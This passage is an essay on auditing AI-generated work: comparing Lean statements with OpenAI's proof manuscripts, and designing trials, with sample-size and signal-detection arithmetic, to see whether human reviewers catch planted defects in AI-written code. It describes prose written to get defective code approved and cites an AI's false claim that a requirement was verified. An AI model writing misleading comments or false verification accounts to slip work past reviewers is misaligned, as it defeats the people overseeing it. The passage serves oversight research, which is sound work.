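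*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between the formal statement, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement that OpenAI advertised, which a reader could confuse. The formalisation established that certain Lean statements follow from Lean's axioms. People have to check whether those statements mean the same as the theorems in the manuscript. Comparing the theorems with the advertised achievement requires knowledge of earlier research, because a correct theorem may be less new or less important than the announcement suggests.

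The result on Connes's rigidity conjecture illustrates the difference. The conjecture says that certain groups are uniquely determined by an algebraic object built from them. OpenAI's formal theorem gives an infinite family of different groups that share the same object. A mathematician, Zhou, independently found a pair of such groups. Either result refutes the conjecture, so Zhou's work supports the advertised claim that the conjecture is false, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger theorem.

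Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 reports on the ten results and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result. Their summaries mostly concern the arguments in the manuscripts, not whether the manuscripts match the Lean statements. For the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, one report recommends major revision because parts of the argument are too compressed to check. If the Lean statement for that chapter is faithful and a sound kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is true, and the gaps only make the manuscript harder to follow. In that case, a reviewer who wants to know whether the theorem is true would do better to compare the statements than to fill in the gaps.

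A preparer who converts a document for review can introduce errors into it. In one case, a manuscript used a bar over a symbol to mean that an event does *not* happen. The reviewer's software dropped the bar when it extracted text from the PDF, and the reviewer reported a mistake in the resulting formula.

The audit also has limits. Its authors took part in the reviews it assesses, AI helped write it, and the 18 reports don't come from 18 independent reviewers.

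OpenAI's October release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, was much larger, with 722 manuscripts. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI cautioned that the others could contain errors. Someone still has to compare each Lean statement with the theorem in its manuscript. At one comparison per working day, 300 would take a reader more than a year.

### Auditing a statement

A preparer can make each comparison faster and less dependent on the author's wording:

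1. Have someone who hasn't seen the submission write the statement from the original request. For the token check, this could be `∀ fresh, tokenOk fresh false = false`. Then try to derive it from the author's theorem in Lean.
2. List every definition that the author's statement depends on, and trace each one back to a trusted library.
3. Replace the author's names with neutral ones, or unfold them, which means putting each definition's content in place of its name. Turn off custom notation too.
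4. Test each definition on cases where the right answer is known, including some that it should exclude.
5. Try to prove something absurd, either from the theorem or from its assumptions alone.
6. Only then read the author's names, docstrings and explanations, and compare them with the formulas.

If the derivation in the first step succeeds, the preparer doesn't need to audit the author's statement, because the independent version is also a proved theorem. Someone still has to check the definitions that the independent version uses, such as `tokenOk`. In the example, the derivation fails because `tokenOk true false` is `true`.

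After the third step, `login_is_secure` becomes `∃ b, f1 b false = false`. A reviewer can see that this concerns a single value of `b`, with no docstring to suggest otherwise. For the fourth step, the reviewer could test `RequiresSignature` on a check that ignores signatures altogether:

```lean
example : RequiresSignature (fun fresh _ => fresh) := ⟨false, rfl⟩
```

Lean accepts this, so the definition includes a check that it should exclude. A few tests can't prove that a definition is right, but general facts about it can add evidence. In the discussion that Rute started, Joseph Myers said that a definition may need supporting lemmas to justify its correctness.

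Extreme values such as zero, one and the empty set are good candidates for the fifth step. They exposed several of the missing assumptions in the *Annals* papers. Browning and colleagues told their AI auditors to test special cases and to look for a disproof, or for a proof much simpler than the paper's. Either would suggest the formal statement was wrong. A preparer can use a model in the same way if they hide the author's docstrings from it. Lean can check any counterexample the model finds, so the preparer doesn't have to trust the model's judgement, but a failure to find one is much weaker evidence.

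### Whether to keep familiar names

The third step could easily go too far. Grothendieck's theorem is about a `NoetherianSpace`, a term that any algebraic geometer knows. If a preparer replaced it with `D1` or unfolded it to Lean's primitives, the reader would have to work out a standard concept before starting on the theorem, and might get it wrong.

Names from Mathlib are also more trustworthy than an author's names, because many people have read and used the definitions behind them. Browning and colleagues relied on Mathlib's definitions wherever they could for this reason. Lean's public benchmark for AI systems likewise favors problems that need few definitions beyond Mathlib's. These are strong reasons to keep library names, as long as the preparer confirms that they come from the library. Printing full names reveals when an author has defined a different `NoetherianSpace` in their own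 namespace, where the short name refers to the author's version.

Even a genuine library definition can surprise a reader. In Lean, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a formula containing a fraction may be true for a reason the reader didn't expect. Similarly, in the library by Zhang and colleagues, `metricEntropy`, which measures how complex a set is, returns 0 when the covering number is infinite. A set too complex to measure therefore gets the same value as a single point. Their main theorem excludes such sets, but someone who reused the definition without that assumption could prove something misleading. Reviewers should keep the familiar name but still test the definition on edge cases.

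Many statements also need concepts that no library contains. Browning and colleagues sorted 207 *Annals* papers by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean, and formalised none of the 74 in the two hardest groups. In the discussion Rute started, Timothy Chow pointed out that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches one in a preprint, even with a cooperative author.

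Company software raises the same problem. Mathlib has no definition of a secure login, so somebody has to write one, such as `RequiresSignature`. The name will sound familiar even though nobody outside the project has examined the definition. A preparer should treat such names as the author's claims and replace them. It would be better still to get the definition from the company that asked for the software.

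## Testing whether reviewers can still find defects

After a preparer strips an artifact's comments, replaces its names and has a trusted model write new ones, reviewers may no longer be able to find defects in it. The direct way to check is to give them code with known defects and count how many they catch.

Earlier experiments partly address whether reviewers can still find defects. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* reports its own results and mentions a study by Wu and colleagues in which annotations containing formally verified assertions improved people's understanding of programs.

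| Comparison | Closest experiment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comments or no comments | Programmers judging postconditions | The functions kept their names and docstrings, and nobody wrote the comments to win approval |
| Words or letters as names | Hofmeister and colleagues | A comment explained every variable |
| Accurate or misleading names | Nguyen and colleagues | Students predicted outputs, and the misleading names were random |
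| Placeholders or generated names | Yang and colleagues | Participants answered questions about the code instead of looking for planted defects |
| With or without verified assertions | Wu and colleagues | The study measured understanding, not detection |

None of these experiments compared stripped, renamed, regenerated and contract versions of the same defective code, or tested a treatment against prose written to get a defect approved.

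### Designing the trial

The trial needs a set of functions known to be sound, and a copy of each with one planted defect. A test should confirm that each copy misbehaves. Reviewers have to see sound functions as well as defective ones, because someone who rejects everything will catch every defect.

A trial that includes only defective items could miss a rise in the number of sound items wrongly rejected, as an experiment with AI reviewers shows. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models checked restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of how carefully another AI system had checked them. For the bad recommendations, the most elaborate account included a false claim that the broken requirement had been verified. The models still rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations,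 whatever the account. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the *good* recommendations to rejecting 96%, while the two strongest models hardly changed. The high detection rate may not carry over to people, or to hidden bugs, since the evidence of each error was on the page.

Each reviewer is then assigned at random to one version:

| Version | What comes with the code | Author's prose that remains |
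|---|---|---|
| Original | The author's names and comments | All of it |
| Stripped | The author's names | Names |
| Renamed | Placeholders | None |
| Regenerated | A trusted model's names and descriptions | None |
| Contract | Placeholders and a formal condition | None, unless the author wrote the condition |

If the contract were correct, a verifier would reject `token_ok` without a reviewer's help. Testing the reviewer therefore requires putting the defect in the contract as well, for instance by using "or" there too.

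The original and stripped versions each need two forms, one with honest prose and one with prose written to mislead. For the honest form, someone describes the function before anyone plants the defect. For the misleading form, a writer who knows about the defect writes prose meant to get it approved, then revises it after seeing what fools a few pilot reviewers. The same writer should also describe the functions without defects, or reviewers could learn to recognise a defect from the style of the comments.

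Comparing a treatment with the honest original shows only what reviewers lose from the treatment. If a test left out the misleading original, stripping could look harmful even though it protects reviewers from the authors they have most reason to worry about.

All reviewers should get the requester's requirement in the same words. Otherwise the trial would partly measure how well they guess what the code is for. They should also see the functions in random order, since they may improve with practice or tire towards the end.

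For each function, the trial records the verdict, the reason, the time taken and the reviewer's confidence. The reason matters because a reviewer can reject defective code over something harmless. Chen and colleagues found that in 98% of correct rejections, the reviewer named the requirement that the recommendation broke. People scoring the reasons shouldn't know which version the reviewer saw, and they should settle the scoring rules before looking at results. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) describes replacing a hand-scoring method because it had counted six claims in four empty AI reviews.

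The postcondition experiment is a good model for the practical details. Each participant judged ten items, because participants in a pilot lost attention after ten. Half the postconditions were correct. The session took 45 to 60 minutes and included three attention checks. The researchers excluded participants who failed any of them and answers given in under 20 seconds. Their statistical models accounted for differences in participants' ability and items' difficulty.

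### Separating discernment from readiness to approve

A treatment can change reviewers' verdicts by making sound and defective code easier to tell apart, or by making reviewers more or less willing to approve code of either kind. *Signal detection theory* separates these effects. It assumes that every artifact gives the reviewer an impression of how sound it is, and that the reviewer approves anything above some threshold. Sound artifacts make a better impression on average, but some defective ones make a better impression than some sound ones.

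*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in units of their spread. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If A is the share of sound artifacts that reviewers approve and F is the false acceptance rate, the standard formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), become

d′ = z(A) − z(F)

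c = −½ [z(A) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The formulas assume that both groups have the same spread. A negative c here means that reviewers lean towards approval. Chen and colleagues count a rejection as the positive answer, so in their paper a negative c means that reviewers lean towards rejection. Anyone comparing studies has to check which convention each one uses.

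In the postcondition experiment, participants accepted 73.9% of the correct postconditions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones:

d′ = z(73.9%) − z(51.0%) ≈ 0.64 − 0.03 ≈ 0.6

This is weak discrimination. Under the same assumptions, people shown a correct and an incorrect postcondition side by side would pick the correct one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

The criterion is about −0.33, which means the participants leaned towards approval. Equally discerning participants without that lean would have accepted 62% of the correct postconditions and 38% of the incorrect ones. Their false acceptance rate would have been 13 points lower, but they would have rejected more correct postconditions and understood the code no better. A treatment that only makes reviewers warier would produce the same pattern. The extra caution may be worth having for a login system, but an organisation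 could get it more easily by telling reviewers to be stricter.

These calculations are unreliable for one person. A reviewer who approves all five sound functions has A = 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction that adds half an approval to the count and one to the number of items, which turns five out of five into 5.5 out of 6, or about 92%. But with so few items, one different verdict can still change d′ a lot, so it makes more sense to compare groups of reviewers.

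### How many judgements a trial needs

A small trial will often find "no significant difference" between two versions even if one of them is much worse. To show that a treatment is acceptable, the organisation has to decide in advance how large a loss it would tolerate and collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

Suppose reviewers find about 60% of the defects in the honest original, and the organisation wants to show that a treatment lowers this by less than 10 percentage points. It accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing a treatment that is 10 points worse, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that makes no difference. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a formula that fits this case. With P for the detection rate and *m* for the tolerated loss, the number of judgements for each version is

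2P(1 − P)(1.645 + 0.842)² / *m*² = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 6.18 / 0.01 ≈ 297.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the 5% and the 80%. All 297 judgements must be of defective functions. The postcondition experiment had about 70 judgements of incorrect postconditions for each kind of comment. Halving the tolerated loss to 5 points would quadruple the number of judgements needed, to nearly 1,200.

The figure of 297 also holds only if the judgements are independent, and several judgements by one person aren't, since a careful reviewer will tend to do well on all of them. If each reviewer judges *n* defective functions and the correlation between one person's judgements is ρ, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. With five defective functions each and a correlation of 0.1, which is only a guess, the factor is 1.4. Each group then needs 416 judgements, or 84 reviewers. There are seven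 groups, because two of the five versions come in two forms, so the whole trial would need nearly 600 people.

Few organisations could manage that. An organisation could instead test only the treatment it plans to use against the two forms of the original, which takes about 250 people. It could also show each reviewer several versions, each of a different function. This needs fewer people, because differences between reviewers largely cancel out, but a reviewer who catches one false comment may distrust every comment after it.

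The trial also needs many different defects. Kwon compared several ways of having AI models review code, using eight pieces of code with planted defects and running each method three times on every piece. One method found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. Treated as 24 independent runs each, this looks like a significant difference (p = 0.017). But the three runs on a piece of code mostly gave the same result, so there were really only eight comparisons. The first method did better on five pieces of code and tied on the other three. If the methods were equally good, five differences would all point the same way with probability

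2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625,

which isn't significant by the usual standard. Kwon concluded that the study needed 12 to 25 pieces of code, and that more runs on the same eight wouldn't help. A trial with hundreds of reviewers and only five defects would have a similar problem, because it would measure how well people find those five.

### Pitfalls in choosing the code and the reviewers

*Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2021) collects mistakes researchers have made in experiments like this one. Feitelson considers unintentionally misleading code perhaps the biggest problem with the code itself. In a well-known early experiment, programmers had to fill in a missing comparison in code that found the smallest of several numbers, but the variable for the result was called `max`. The only clue to the real purpose was the variable's large starting value.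 In a review trial, a name like that in a supposedly sound function would lead people to reject it, and the false alarm would count against the original version even though no dishonest author caused it. A pilot can show which sound functions confuse people.

Planting a defect can also leave clues. Feitelson criticises the name-converting program that Schankin and colleagues used. It mistakenly called a lower-casing function it didn't need and never called the capitalising one, so an alert reader could guess that something was wrong. Similarly, if a programmer replaces the call to `verify_signature` with a check that a signature exists, the unused import may reveal the defect.

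The choice of defects affects which treatment looks best. Feitelson recommends distinguishing errors of commission, where code is wrong, from errors of omission, where code is missing. The `or` in `token_ok` is an error of commission. If the function never checked the signature, no line would look wrong, and a reviewer could find the problem only by knowing what the code should do. Removing prose will probably hurt reviewers more when they look for omissions, so a trial should include both kinds. Syntax errors are not useful because the compiler finds them.

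Reviewers who recognise a textbook sorting algorithm may judge it from memory, which would make names and comments seem not to matter. Even if the experimenter changes the algorithm, they may still see the familiar version. Feitelson cites an experiment in which unusual start or end conditions in a standard loop caused many more mistakes. Loops that counted down took slightly longer to understand, but didn't have the same effect on errors. He concludes that time and accuracy may measure different things and advises caution about combining them into one score. The distinction also matters to a preparer, because slower reviews take up working hours and less accurate ones let defects through.

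Poorly chosen placeholders can make renaming look worse than it needs to. Feitelson criticises a method that swaps letters throughout each name, which turned `countSameCharsAtSamePosition` into `ecoamKayiEoaikAmKayiEckqmqca`. He prefers consecutive letters or names like `num1` and `num2`.

Most experiments use students because they are easy to recruit. Students may lack the practical experience to identify the central issue in a problem, though Feitelson notes that they may follow instructions more faithfully than professionals. He also thinks dividing participants into students and professionals is too simple, since many students have worked as programmers. Knowledge of the language and the subject matters more. For `token_ok`, participants should know what a signature is for. The best participants are the people who will do the real reviews.

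Short functions make a trial manageable, but they leave out much of a reviewer's work, such as finding the part of a large system that matters, and they probably lead the trial to underestimate how much stripping hinders reviewers. Including a few larger changes would give a rough idea of the size of the underestimate.

### When approvals rise over time

Reviewers may also behave differently after months of reviewing similar code. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed 400 people over 207 days. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. On average, a reviewer's approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second half. About 52% of the reviewers approved more often and 28% less often. Approvals of human-written pull requests showed no trend over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't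 become more lenient in general.

This could be habituation, in which people check less carefully after many uneventful reviews. But Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, and they had no data on defects. A rise in approvals by itself is compatible with very different changes in security. In this made-up example, the first row uses the acceptance rates from the postcondition experiment:

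| Situation | Share of submissions with defects | Sound code approved | Defective code approved | Overall approval rate | Bad approvals per 100 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 74% | 51% | 62% | 26 |
| Reviewers become more lenient | 50% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 28 |
| Reviewers become more discerning | 50% | 90% | 44% | 67% | 22 |
| Authors submit better code | 30% | 74% | 51% | 67% | 15 |

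The approval rate rises by the same five points in all three cases, but the number of bad approvals goes up in one and down in the other two. A higher approval rate after a treatment is just as ambiguous. If reviewers approve more code after a model has rewritten the names, they may understand the code better, or the fluent names may have made them less careful.

The wording of review comments is also a poor warning sign. Yu and colleagues found no steady decline in four measures of how varied, specific and constructive reviewers' comments were. A classifier based on subtler changes in the comments distinguished early reviews from late ones only slightly better than labelling every review "late" (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.74 against 0.71).

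### Planting defects in everyday reviews

An organisation can tell these explanations apart by continuing to plant defects after the trial. Occasionally, the preparer adds a known defect to a sound change and puts the result in the review queue, with a safeguard that prevents anyone from merging it. The preparer also queues some changes known to be sound. If approvals rise overall but reviewers approve both kinds of test change at the same rates as before, the submitted code has probably improved. If they approve more of both kinds, they have become more lenient.

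The trial's detection rate is a poor guide to everyday reviews, because half the functions in the trial were defective. Defects may be much rarer in real work, and people tend to miss rare things. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. Making the targets rare could raise the share that people missed from 10% to 30–40% or more, mainly because searchers shifted their criterion and more readily answered that nothing was there.

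Planting defects makes them more common, so it may partly counteract the effect of their rarity, but it won't necessarily make reviewers better at telling defective code from sound code. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested the idea with volunteers searching simulated scans. Real targets appeared in 4% of the images, and planted ones raised the total to 44%. They compared this with having two people check every scan, which took the same amount of work. In the more realistic of their two experiments, planting targets raised both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, while the volunteers' ability to tell scans with targets from scans without them stayed about the same. The experiments were small, and searching an image is unlike reading code. If code reviewers respond the same way, they will catch more defects but also object to more sound code.

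Caruso and colleagues describe several studies in which telling people after each answer whether they were right made them more inclined to overlook rare targets, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Chen and Howe gave feedback only on the planted targets. A preparer could likewise tell reviewers which planted defects they missed, without confirming every correct approval.

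A handful of planted defects is too few to judge an individual reviewer. If someone finds 12 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. With 100 planted defects spread across a team, the margin of error falls to about 10 points either way, which is small enough to notice a large decline but not a small one.
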